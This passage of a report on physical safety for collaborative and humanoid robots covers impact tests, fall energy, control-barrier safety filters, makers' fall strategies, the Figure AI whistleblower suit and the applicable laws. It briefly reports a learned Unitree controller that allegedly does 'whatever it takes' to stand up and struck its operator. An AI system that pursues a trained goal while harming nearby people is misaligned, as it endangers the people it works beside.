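The team then added fuses to the two designs with tendons, choosing 6.3 amperes because it was the lowest rating that still let the arm move normally. The second joint's fuse blew after 23 milliseconds with elastic tendons and after 3.6 milliseconds with rigid ones. The fuse didn't lower the peak force in either case, but it did cut the lasting force to zero, so the motors would no longer press on a trapped person. A more sensitive fuse wouldn't solve the problem of the first impact, because an arm needs large currents just to accelerate.

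Fuses also suit the BioRob better than they suit most robots. Its links weigh little and partly balance each other, so cutting the current is safe. A heavier arm that lost power on top of someone would still press on them with its weight.

Springs helped in the BioRob but softer joints did not help in DLR's arm, probably because the BioRob's links are lighter and the target was softer. The BioRob's links are so light that the rotors make up most of its effective mass when the tendons are rigid. Elastic tendons reduce that effective mass from 0.52 to 0.12 kilograms. A neck is also softer than a forehead, so the contact lasts longer and the spring has time to act. Haddadin and colleagues likewise expected that softer joints might reduce the force on soft body parts such as the arm.

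Moving the motors out of the joints reduces the peak by more than half, the largest reduction in the table. A designer can make that change only before the prototype is built, while a crew can add a fuse at any time.

### Edges and points

Tests with a blunt impactor don't show what injuries a robot could cause while holding a screwdriver or a circuit board. For *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran 720 impacts on pig feet, whose claws and middle section resemble human fingers and the back of the hand. The foot hung on one pendulum so it could swing away. A second pendulum, with an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kilograms, represented the robot and struck the foot at 0.25 to 2 metres per second with one of three metal tools.

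Of the 714 valid impacts, 94 left no visible mark, 268 left an imprint in the skin, 333 cut it, and 19 went deeper and damaged the bone or the membrane around it. None broke a bone completely. The table gives the share of impacts that cut the skin when the struck limb had an effective mass of 6.4 kilograms.

| Tool | Speeds up to 2 m/s | Speeds up to 1 m/s | Speeds up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
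| Right-angled wedge | 32% | 8% | 0% |
| Pointed corner | 63% | 32% | 17% |
| Metal sheet, 1.5 mm thick | 40% | 6% | 0% |

Slowing down prevented most cuts, but the corner still caused some. In the group's earlier tests on trapped claws, impacts at 0.25 metres per second or faster easily cut the skin. When the foot could swing away, injuring it took more than twice the mass and speed.

Force was a poor predictor of cuts. The corner cut the skin at an average of 448 newtons, but the results varied so widely that some cuts must have happened at well under half that force. The 280 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief blow to the hand would therefore not reliably prevent cuts. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) lists "no sharp contacts" among the specification's requirements, so the force limits apply only after someone has blunted or covered the tool.

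The pig tests used dead tissue, which can't show whether an imprint would have become a bruise, and pig skin varies in thickness. The force sensor took only 300 readings a second, so it may have missed the highest forces, and readings above 500 newtons were outside its range. The counts of cuts are more reliable than the force measurements, since the researchers could see and feel the damage.

### Were the 2006 limits too strict?

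Haddadin and colleagues argued that the limits in the 2006 robot standard, 0.25 metres per second or 150 newtons, were more than ten times stricter than the human body requires. They had good evidence for blunt impacts in which the body is free to move. A head that falls three millimetres lands at about 0.25 metres per second, which is too slow to break a bone.

Much of the disagreement is about what a limit is meant to prevent. The DLR team compared the standard with the forces that break bones, whereas the later limits in ISO/TS 15066 aim to prevent pain. Under the pain limits, an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms may approach a face that is free to move at no more than 0.15 metres per second. According to the collision model, the same arm would have to move at almost 1.4 metres per second to break the upper jaw, so the difference in aim alone accounts for a ninefold difference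 in speed.

A worker who shares a bench with a robot every day has good reason to expect protection from more than broken bones. As the DLR team acknowledged, the 2006 standard also kept the robot slow so that people could get out of its way, which crash tests can't measure.

Although the old standard's single limit was too strict for a head that was free to move, it was too lax for trapped body parts. The 2,350-kilogram machine complied with the standard at 0.25 metres per second, but at that speed it could still break a trapped jaw, even with its brakes on. The DLR team itself pointed out that sharp tools might need lower limits than the standard set.

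A prototype's crew can keep planned contact below the pain limits and use the fracture thresholds to estimate what would happen if one of the robot's own limits failed. An arm that could reach 3 metres per second if its speed cap failed could break a jaw, so the crew should keep faces out of its reach, even if it is gentle in normal use.

### Matching the limit to the injury

A power limit alone prevents few injuries. An arm that has stalled against someone's chest, like the one that killed the Michigan operator in 1984, delivers no power however hard it presses. A power limit also doesn't prevent hard blows, because a motor held to 80 watts, the figure in the 2006 standard, can accelerate an effective mass of 4 kilograms to more than 6 metres per second in one second.

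| Injury | What reduces it | What helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Free blow to the head | Lower speed, padding, an effective mass well under 17 kg | Torque limiters, collision detection |
| Chest compressed in a free blow | Lower speed, lower effective mass | A low HIC score |
| First blow to a trapped body part | Lower speed, lower effective mass | Torque limiters |
| Lasting squeeze | Torque limits, collision detection, a way to release the person | Speed and power limits |
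| Cut or puncture | Blunt or covered tools, lower speed | Force limits meant for blunt contact |

The crew needs to limit both speed and force wherever a robot could trap someone. *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022), a study from the robot maker ABB, treats these limits as separate aims and calculates peak forces and permissible speeds together.

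None of these limits accounts for the robot knocking a person over. A head that drops 1.5 metres hits the floor at about 5.4 metres per second, faster than any robot moved in the DLR tests, and cadaver heads dropped from one to two metres suffered skull fractures. A push below every pain limit can still cause a serious injury if the person is off balance and falls onto a concrete floor.

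## Do limits hold when a robot falls or learns its own movements?

Capping a motor's force or speed doesn't stop a robot from falling. When a fixed industrial arm develops a fault, the usual safe response is to cut its power, because brakes then close on the joints and hold the arm in place. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only while its controller keeps correcting its balance. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said of a loss of power, "If you do that with a humanoid, it can fall over and crush you."

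### The energy in a fall

An 80-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor can lose at most 80 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 706 joules, in a fall. A person it landed on would receive less, because the centre of mass of a robot lying flat is still some way above the floor, and the floor and the robot's joints absorb part of the energy. But a small fraction of 706 joules could fracture a skull. The same robot walking at 1.5 metres per second has only 90 joules of kinetic energy, so even with a perfect speed cap it has nearly eight times as much energy stored in its height.

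How hard the robot hits someone depends on how far it has already fallen. If it topples stiffly about its feet, with its weight spread evenly over a height L of 1.8 metres, then at a tilt of θ from upright its head moves at

v = √(3gL(1 − cos θ)).

| Tilt | Height of the robot's head | Energy released | Speed of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.56 m | 95 J | 2.7 m/s |
| 60° | 0.90 m | 353 J | 5.1 m/s |
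| 90° | at the floor | 706 J | 7.3 m/s |

A falling robot hits an adult standing close to it early in the fall. It hits a child, or a technician kneeling to free a cable, later and much harder. This robot's head has an effective mass of about 27 kilograms, a third of the robot's total mass. The robot can fall without moving any of its joints, so a cap on joint speed has no effect on the fall.

A person nearby also has little time to get away. From a lean of 5 degrees, the robot takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor. Someone who needs half a second to react and then steps back at 1.5 metres per second will have moved 1.2 metres by then, which is still within the robot's length. Stepping sideways would be safer.

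Humanoids are also getting heavier. Mint reports that some approach 200 pounds (91 kilograms). InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026), a Russian-language news item, reports that Agility's newest robot weighs 128.8 kilograms and is 180 centimetres tall. If its centre of mass is also 0.9 metres above the ground, a fall could release about 1,140 joules, and a 22.7-kilogram box held at 1.2 metres would add another 270.

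A robot whose joints lock when the power fails topples like a post. If the joints go limp, the knees fold and the body drops close to the feet. In free fall, the hips would drop 60 centimetres in a third of a second and land at 3.4 metres per second. A limp robot lands on a smaller area of floor, but anyone holding it has almost no time to let go.

### Stopping without falling

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its Digit robot had only one dedicated safety function, a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell whenever it lost communication with the controller.

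Agility next put a safety computer inside Digit to intervene if the main software made a bad decision. It also gave the robot a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the actuators keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that the safety computer's functions meet level d, which strong industrial robots generally need.

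One switch can cut a robot's power, but a controlled stop on two legs requires a charged battery, working motors, accurate sensors and sound balance software. A level d safety computer can reliably order the stop, but the robot may still fall if the balance software is at fault. Agility acknowledges that these additions weren't enough to protect people, and says that every Digit it had deployed up to then worked behind barriers.

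Cutting the power can be safe when a robot is hanging from a tight, strong strap on a test stand or already lying on the floor, because it can't fall. The emergency-stop button should therefore cut the power immediately in both cases, but make a freely walking robot kneel first.

### Two accidents at performances

The last of these settings might have prevented an injury that Futurism reported in February 2026. Footage shows a Unitree G1 losing its balance in front of a crowd in China. A man who seems to be its operator tries to grab it, and the robot thrashes its limbs as it hits the ground, striking him in the nose. The footage later shows him with a nosebleed.

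Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot maker, explained the thrashing by writing that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". This is plausible, because a controller rewarded for getting up in a simulation without people would not be penalized there for kicking someone. Futurism notes that other G1 robots often thrash when they fall.

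But the footage doesn't show which program was running, and Chen works for a competitor. A balance controller that keeps running after the feet leave the floor could produce similar movements, which is how Cix Liv explained the robot that brought down its crane. Unitree's engineers could tell these explanations apart by repeating the fall in an empty room with the recovery program turned off.

In either case, the software could switch off the motors once the robot had tipped too far to recover, and let it get up only once an operator confirmed that nobody was near. The operator could also have let it fall. People naturally try to catch an expensive machine, so a crew that doesn't want this has to say so before the test.

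Mint mentions a June 2026 accident in which another humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China. The robot was reportedly also a G1, controlled remotely by an operator. Even if so, we can't tell from the remote control alone whether the person or the software was at fault. The robot may not have chosen the kick, but an operator often selects only the movement, and the robot's own controller works out how to move each joint. Either way, the child was within reach of a robot performing fast movements.

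Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that they knew of nobody a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. They have an interest in saying this, and the claim doesn't cover near misses. Futurism recounts a whistleblower's allegation that a Figure AI robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a deep gash in the steel door.

The hours of operation are also too few to show that serious injuries are rare. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even with no serious injuries in that time, by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 3/65,000 per hour, or about one injury every 11 years for a robot that works 2,000 hours a year. Most of those hours were also behind barriers, so they provide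 little evidence about working beside people.

### How a filter restrains a learned controller

Engineers can't list a learned controller's movements in advance, so they put a separate layer between the controller and the motors. The simplest layer is a fixed cap on each joint's torque and speed, which applies however the controller tries to move. But because each cap covers only one joint, an arm can stay below all its caps and still swing its hand into the robot's own head or into a person.

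A safety filter checks the movement as a whole. Engineers first define a safe set, which is the collection of positions and speeds they consider acceptable. They describe it with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a robot that must stay at least half a metre from a person, h can be the distance between them minus 0.5. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

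dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that sets how fast the robot may approach the edge. A function for which such an action always exists is a control barrier function.

With α set to 2 per second, a robot 1.5 metres from a stationary person may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre it may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and at half a metre it has to stop. If the robot obeys the inequality, h never falls below h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so a robot that starts inside the safe set stays there.

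The filter changes the controller's command as little as possible. In Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, the general form of this calculation is to find the action u that makes

‖u − u_proposed‖²

as small as possible while still satisfying the inequality. If the controller proposes walking towards the person at 0.6 metres per second from 1 metre away, the filter passes the command unchanged. If it proposes 1.6, the filter reduces it to 1.

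Motors produce acceleration, not speed, so a filter also has to make the robot brake in time. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use this rule for a joint approaching the end of its range:

acceleration ≤ −λ × speed + (λ²/4ζ²) × remaining angle,

where λ sets how late the joint may brake and ζ is at least 1. Suppose λ is 10 per second, ζ is 1, and the joint is turning at 1 radian per second with 0.2 radians left. The right-hand side is −10 + 25 × 0.2, or −5 radians per second squared. The joint has to be slowing down already, whatever the learned controller wants.

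*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes filters for learned controllers that copy a reference movement. One kind corrects the reference movement before the controller receives it, and another corrects the commands the controller sends to the joints. Neither requires retraining the controller. A crew that distrusts a new controller needs the second kind, because the controller can depart from even a corrected reference.

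### Tests on real humanoids

Muraccioli and colleagues tested their filter on a Unitree H1 with 19 joints. The learned controller's training had already discouraged violations, since runs tended to end when the robot exceeded a limit. On the real robot, the controller still broke limits 10.04 times a second, and the filter reduced this to 0.80. The filter also let the H1 run for longer under aggressive speed commands, because fewer violations meant fewer automatic shutdowns. On the Kinova Gen3, a fixed seven-joint arm, the filter eliminated violations.

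With the filter, the H1 still broke a limit 0.80 times a second, or 48 times a minute. The count doesn't show how large each violation was, and a crew could allow for small errors by setting the filter's limits slightly below the real ones. But the filter is far less reliable than a safety-rated function, which at level d must average less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a violation here isn't necessarily a dangerous failure. Even so, a crew couldn't rely on this filter alone to protect a technician from an H1. The limits also applied to the robot's joints and to collisions between its own parts, not to the force on a person.

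The filter produced no violations in simulation, where its model of the robot was almost exact. On the real robot, it had to estimate outside forces. Muraccioli and colleagues think a delay in this estimate when the feet hit the ground probably contributed to the remaining violations of the joint-speed limit. The H1 has no force sensors in its feet, so the software inferred the load from the torque at the knees.

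Their mathematical guarantee therefore assumes that some action always satisfies all the limits together, and that the error in the predicted acceleration stays below a known bound δ. Even then, a joint may exceed its speed limit by up to about δ/λ. If δ is 5 radians per second squared and λ is 10 per second, the excess can reach about half a radian per second. Raising λ reduces this excess but lets the joint approach its limit more sharply.

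Lee and colleagues simulated a humanoid whose links were each 20 per cent heavier than its controller assumed, then commanded its hands to follow circles that would hit its torso. An ordinary barrier filter failed to prevent about half of the collisions. Adding a safety margin to the filter's inequality prevented every collision at cautious settings. In the example with the person, the margin might reduce every permitted approach speed by 0.1 metres per second, so the robot would stop five centimetres earlier.

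While their real robot, the 1.8-metre TOCABI, balanced on one leg, the filter kept each hand within 62 centimetres of its shoulder, even when the commanded movement would have taken the hand further. TOCABI used a conventional controller, so the test covered the filter but not learned movement. The robot weighed 102 kilograms, but its model used 96. Underestimating the mass also weakens the filter, and engineers have to choose the margin before they know how large the error is.

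The guarantee is harder to obtain for legged robots, because the forces on the robot change abruptly whenever a foot lands, slips or hits something unexpected. For this reason, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, call it "exceptionally difficult" to construct valid barrier functions for walking. Their filter for a four-legged robot simulates the next five footsteps and searches for other footholds if it predicts a collision. In simulation, this worked better than filters using a simplified model of the robot, but it didn't eliminate contact with obstacles. It also needs the obstacles' positions, and it updates its plan only three times a second, so a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves half a metre between updates.

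### Learned controllers that meet a filter

A filter can also disrupt the controller. A controller learns how the robot responds to its commands, so if a filter overrides some of them, the robot may end up in positions that did not occur in training. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) reports such mismatches and addresses them by training the controller further with the filter in place. Compared with training that used only the filter, this reduced the time spent outside the limits by 91 per cent for one existing controller and 21 per cent for another. It also reduced the corrections the filter had to make.

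Another approach uses the filter only during training. *CBF-RL* (2025) filters the actions a controller tries and also rewards it for choosing safe ones. The trained controller then runs without the filter, which *CBF-RL* demonstrates on a humanoid climbing stairs. Running without the filter saves computation and prevents it from overruling the controller, but it also removes an independent check, which a prototype's crew needs most when the controller is new. The crew can train with the filter and still keep it on during tests.

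### When the robot has no safe action left

Whether a robot can still avoid someone depends on its speed and grip as well as its distance. A robot moving at 2 metres per second with 10 centimetres left has to brake at 20 metres per second squared, but feet with a friction coefficient of 0.6 slip at about 6. No filter can find a safe action in that situation, because none exists. *Can I join you?* (2026) uses a barrier filter to move humanoids around a group. It describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collision, because the filter also has to respect the limits of the actuators.

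*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for a Unitree G1 that chooses an action even when none is acceptable. A learned program estimates, for each possible action, how far any part of the robot would later enter a protected region, such as the space around a person. If an acceptable action exists, the filter chooses one close to what the controller proposed. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the smallest predicted intrusion, even if the robot falls as a result.

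The team compared controllers over 4,096 simulated runs. A run counted as safe if the robot stayed out of the protected region, whether or not it fell. The barrier filter in the table uses a simplified model of the robot and was run at its most cautious setting.

| | No filter | Barrier filter | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe runs while walking | 80.37% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Safe runs after a push | 21.53% | 84.52% | 85.45% |
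| Average deepest intrusion when every method failed | 25 cm | 17 cm | 15 cm |

Both filters help greatly, but they differ by less than one percentage point after a push, which could be due to chance with this number of runs. FAITH's advantage was clearer in walking, where the robot followed commands better at the same level of safety. After a push, the robot did its walking task much worse with FAITH than with the others, because it gave up its balance to keep clear of the protected region.

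On a real G1, the team used boxes to represent a person. The robot recovered its balance after a light push, and after a stronger one it fell away from the boxes onto its legs and torso. The team presented these as demonstrations and gave no success rates. They didn't measure how hard the robot would hit a person, and the study's learned estimates provide no formal guarantee. The laser scanner updated ten times a second, and a walking person moves 15 centimetres between updates.

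A robot that falls away from one person may fall towards another, and a filter can account for both people only if it detects both. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that engineers also build caution into the controller's normal behaviour, because a filter that acts only at the last moment may have to intervene abruptly or may find no solution.

### How makers handle falls

Agility presented Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work without barriers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the robot moves aside or stands still when it detects a person at a distance, and may squat into a seated position if the person comes very close. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops down as a person comes round a corner.

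Sitting lowers the robot's centre of mass under control, before a fault can make it drop suddenly, and leaves the robot in a position from which it can't easily topple. But sitting takes time. If, for illustration, Digit needed 0.3 seconds to detect someone and 1.5 seconds to sit, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover 2.7 metres before it finished. Someone who appeared from behind a shelf 1.5 metres away would reach the robot while it was still moving. A crew would have to measure the real times to know how close a blind corner can be.

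Agility defines its aim, "cooperative safety", as sharing a space with people at a safe distance. It therefore uses sensors instead of a fence, and doesn't claim that its robot Digit is safe to touch. Claims Journal reports that legged humanoids are still less predictable than wheeled robots and pose a bigger safety risk near people. A draft international standard for robots that balance is still in committee.

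The German company Neura assumes that some falls will happen anyway. Its two-legged 4NE1 weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms), the same as the robot in the calculation above. Neura's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee stops responding, for example, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This keeps the robot from landing on someone a metre and a half away, but the energy is the same, and a technician holding the robot or kneeling beside it could still be underneath. The method also needs enough working joints to steer the fall, which a robot may not have after a complete loss of power.

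Dexmate avoids most of the problem of falling by using wheels. A humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and 12 centimetres behind its toes can lean forward less than 8 degrees before it passes its balance point. A wheeled robot with its centre of mass 0.3 metres up and its wheels 0.3 metres to either side can lean 45 degrees. It can also stand still without power, so switching it off is again a reasonable way to make it safe, once the wheel brakes are on and the arms can hold their load.

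A wheeled robot that reaches warehouse racks can still fall, although Dexmate's co-founder Yuzhe Qin said of the design, "It will not fall." If the wheeled robot in this example weighs 100 kilograms and holds a 20-kilogram box 2 metres up and 0.8 metres out to the side, the angle at which it tips drops from 45 degrees to about 16. A sudden stop or the edge of a ramp could then tip it over. Wheels also can't climb stairs, so they suit a prototype only if its eventual job doesn't involve any.

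Nvidia's safety system for humanoids interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Agility uses Nvidia hardware to detect people around Digit 5. Amit Goel of Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that the safety system and the robot's control system need to communicate often, and that the company built its software so that both can run together. Frequent communication can prevent needless stops, but it can also let one fault affect both systems. A crew would need to check that the safety system still works when the control system freezes or sends it false data.

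| Measure | What has to keep working | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting when a person is near (Agility) | Detection of people, legs, balance control | The person arrives before the robot is seated |
| Controlled collapse (Neura) | Enough joints to direct the fall | Someone is holding the robot or under it |
| Wheeled base (Dexmate) | Wheel brakes, limits on high loads | A high or outstretched load tips the robot |
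| Separate safety system (Nvidia) | Sensors, its own computing, a safe way to stop | A correct order to stop makes a legged robot fall |

A legged robot could combine several of these measures by using a separate safety system to detect people, sitting when they come close, and folding up if a joint fails on the way down. But all of the measures except the wheeled base need power and at least some working joints. If the battery disconnects while a legged robot is standing, only a strap or an empty floor around it reliably protects the crew.

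## Who should decide how strong a prototype may be?

The company that built a walking robot usually decides when its strap can come off and when a technician may stand beside it. The company's engineers know the actuators, the controller and the latest faults better than any outsider, and they can change the test plan the same day if something goes wrong. But the company pays for each day of delay, while the technician suffers most of the harm if the robot hits them.

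A company can save money by skipping tests that cost more than its own expected loss from an injury, even when they cost less than the expected loss to everyone, including the injured person. Suppose another day of tests would cost $50,000, and skipping it would raise the chance of a serious injury by 1 percentage point. If the injury would cost the company $1 million and everyone together $10 million, the company saves $50,000 by skipping the tests and expects to lose only $10,000, while the expected loss to everyone is $100,000. These figures are illustrative, but in the United States the company's loss can be low because workers' compensation insurance pays injured employees and in most cases prevents them from suing their employer.

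Builders can reply that an accident would cost them far more than that. Investors valued the American humanoid maker Figure AI at $39 billion in September 2025, so a 1 per cent fall after an injury would cost its shareholders $390 million. With a K of that size, the company would run the extra tests. But its value falls only if investors hear of the injury, so a company with a lot to lose has a reason to hide accidents as well as prevent them.

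### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure dismissed him for warning its executives that its robots could seriously hurt people. Figure denies this.

Gruendel's central claim about strength concerns the company's F.02 humanoid. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that, according to Gruendel, impact tests measured blows twenty times above the threshold of pain. Gruendel estimated that the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges in the complaint that a robot punched a refrigerator and gashed its steel door, but reports differ on the depth of the gash. Robotics & Automation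 News (2025) gives three-quarters of an inch (1.9 centimetres) and credits Futurism, but Landymore's Futurism article quotes the complaint as saying a quarter of an inch (0.6 centimetres). Thubron also gives the smaller figure in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*.

Gruendel alleges that he prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors and that Figure's chief engineer "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed. He also alleges that the engineer removed a safety feature from the robot because he disliked how it looked. Gruendel says his weekly safety meetings with the chief executive became fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, adds that Figure dropped work on certifying the emergency stop, and that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers or training. In one alleged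 incident, a robot came within two feet (60 centimetres) of kicking someone in the head.

Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company gave a different reason at the time, a change in business direction, and that he had received a raise and a good review weeks earlier. If he is right about the review, it weakens Figure's explanation, although companies sometimes give a departing employee a vague reason to avoid an argument. Kalil also quotes a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach", but the post was about the robot's battery, so it doesn't contradict his complaints about impacts.

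The news reports give two ratios from the impact tests, twenty times the pain limit and twice the force needed to fracture a skull, but no force in newtons. The standards' pain limit for a brief blow to the hand or chest is 280 newtons, and twenty times that is 5,600. In experiments that Haddadin and colleagues cite, forces of 2,000 to 3,000 newtons over small contact areas broke foreheads, so 5,600 would be about twice the fracture force. If Gruendel instead used the 140-newton limit for lasting contact, the result would be 2,800 newtons, which could fracture a skull but is not twice the force needed.

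The result also depends on what the robot hit. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms hits a fixed target with about 1.4 times the force it would exert on a free 4-kilogram head of the same stiffness. If the F.02 hit a fixed sensor with twice the fracture force, a free head would receive about 1.4 times the fracture force, or less if the sensor was harder than a head.

Neither correction would make the robot safe to stand beside. The claim about its strength isn't surprising, since the German crash tests and simulations suggest that many strong robots could break facial bones at walking speed. The more important disputes are whether Figure let people work near the F.02 without adequate protection and why it fired the person who objected.

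DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a French law firm's note, explains the legal grounds for Gruendel's claim against Figure. One section of California's Labor Code protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Another creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions. Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings. He also relies on a general rule against dismissals that violate public policy.

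These reports date from the weeks after the filing, before a court had tested either account. Figure had not yet filed a response when Kalil wrote. Gruendel seeks lost pay, damages and penalties. Winning them might deter other companies from dismissing safety engineers, but it wouldn't require Figure to retest the robot or limit its strength.

### A standard for robots that balance

Figure and its rivals have no finished international safety standard to follow for robots that actively keep their balance. BSI, the British standards body, describes the gap in a proposal for a new standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that arise when they move around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

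The new standard, ISO 25785-1, would fill the gap for robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement, with or without arms. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. After the committee agrees on a draft, ISO's wider membership has to comment and vote. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. Novanta, which supplies robot makers, belongs to the working group along with manufacturers and safety engineers.

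The standard will not cover some of the hardest environments. According to DIN, the German standards body, the European version, which began in January 2026, excludes hazards related to underground use, explosive or corrosive surroundings, and loads such as molten metal. Noble Machines would therefore need other rules for some of the mining and chemical work it plans for its humanoid.

Household robots come under separate standards. A revision of ISO 13482 completed its enquiry stage in November 2024, but a standards catalogue still listed it as unpublished, with a planned date of March 2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is only a working draft, would set common requirements for service and industrial robots. A company that tests a household humanoid in a closed laboratory doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the robot is meant for homes but is being tested away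 from the public.

Companies can generally choose whether to follow an ISO standard, unless a law or contract requires it. A standard also leaves many decisions to the people who use the machine. For example, the term "collaborative" in ISO 10218:2025 applies only to a whole application, so a crew that fits a new gripper has to assess the application again.

### Which laws reach an unsold prototype

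Product-safety law mostly applies when someone sells a machine or puts it to its intended use. Workplace-safety law applies earlier, because a technician needs protection from a prototype as much as from a finished product.

| Law | When it applies | Does it protect a prototype's testers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Sale, or first use for the intended purpose | Usually not |
| EU AI Act | Sale or use, and some tests in real-world conditions | Usually not in a laboratory |
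| EU directive on safety at work (1989) | Whenever employees are at work | Yes |
| US Occupational Safety and Health Act (1970) | Whenever employees are at work | Yes, if they are employees |

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in a laboratory. Whether this covers a company's product prototype is open to argument, since the prototype's main purpose may be to develop something to sell. But a company that only tests an unfinished robot usually hasn't sold it or put it into service, so the regulation wouldn't apply anyway. That changes if the company gives the robot a regular job in its own factory, even if it never sells one.

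Companies can also show an unfinished machine at a trade fair if a sign says that it doesn't comply and can't yet be sold. They have to protect the people watching, which matters for humanoids that perform in front of crowds.

The regulation has special rules for finished machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase aimed at systems that use machine learning. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If a learned system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the robot, an independent body must assess it before sale.

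These rules apply less clearly to a learned walking controller. The controller mainly moves the robot, but a legged robot may also need it to stop without falling over. Lawyers could also dispute whether a controller counts as evolving if engineers train it once in simulation and then leave it unchanged. Builders who expect to sell in Europe have good reason to resolve these questions during prototype testing, because they may otherwise have to replace the controller just before launch.

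European employers already have duties to the people who test a robot. The 1989 directive requires them to assess risks, deal with them at their source where possible, and prefer measures that protect everyone over those that protect one person. They must consult workers when they introduce new technology. They must also appoint people to work on safety and may not put them at a disadvantage for that work.

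The United States has no federal workplace standard written specifically for robots. Employers must follow general rules on subjects such as machine guards and lockout, and they have a "general duty" to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation of this duty, the regulator OSHA must show that such a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. The duty protects employees, so a student who tests a university's robot but isn't on the university's payroll may not have the same protection.

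A company's own measurements can help show that it recognised a hazard. If Figure's tests did measure a force above the level that fractures skulls, the company would struggle to claim it didn't know a blow could be dangerous. A careless company therefore has a reason not to measure. Regulators can reduce that incentive by treating the danger of a strong, fast robot as common knowledge in the industry. Once ISO 25785-1 is available, OSHA could also use it as evidence of what the industry knows and which precautions are feasible, even if companies don't have to follow it.

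California also requires employers to have a written injury-prevention programme, look for hazards when they bring in new equipment, and let staff report dangers without fear of reprisal. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses when he joined. If that is true, existing law already addressed part of the problem, and better enforcement might have helped more than a new rule about robots.

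None of these workplace laws sets a maximum force for a prototype, so the employer chooses the limit. A regulator normally examines that choice only after a complaint, an inspection or an injury.

### The builders' case against early rules

Rules written before anyone has much experience with a machine can set the wrong limits. The 2006 limits for robots near people, for example, were too strict for free impacts and too lax for trapped body parts, and robot makers had to work with them for years. A fixed cap on a humanoid's knee torque could also do harm by making falls more likely.

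Builders also argue that outside approval is too slow for prototype testing. If an outside body needed five working days to approve each of the 31 steps in the earlier example, the approvals would add 155 working days, or about seven months. A large company can keep paying its engineers during such a delay, but a small one may run out of money, leaving fewer companies to try safer designs.

A delay can also lead to deaths if the finished robot would take over dangerous work. To judge this argument, a regulator would need to know how many injuries the robot is likely to prevent and how much sooner it would arrive without the rule. Builders rarely have good evidence for either while the machine is still a prototype. A longer test programme may not delay the product much if it catches a fault that would otherwise cause a recall.

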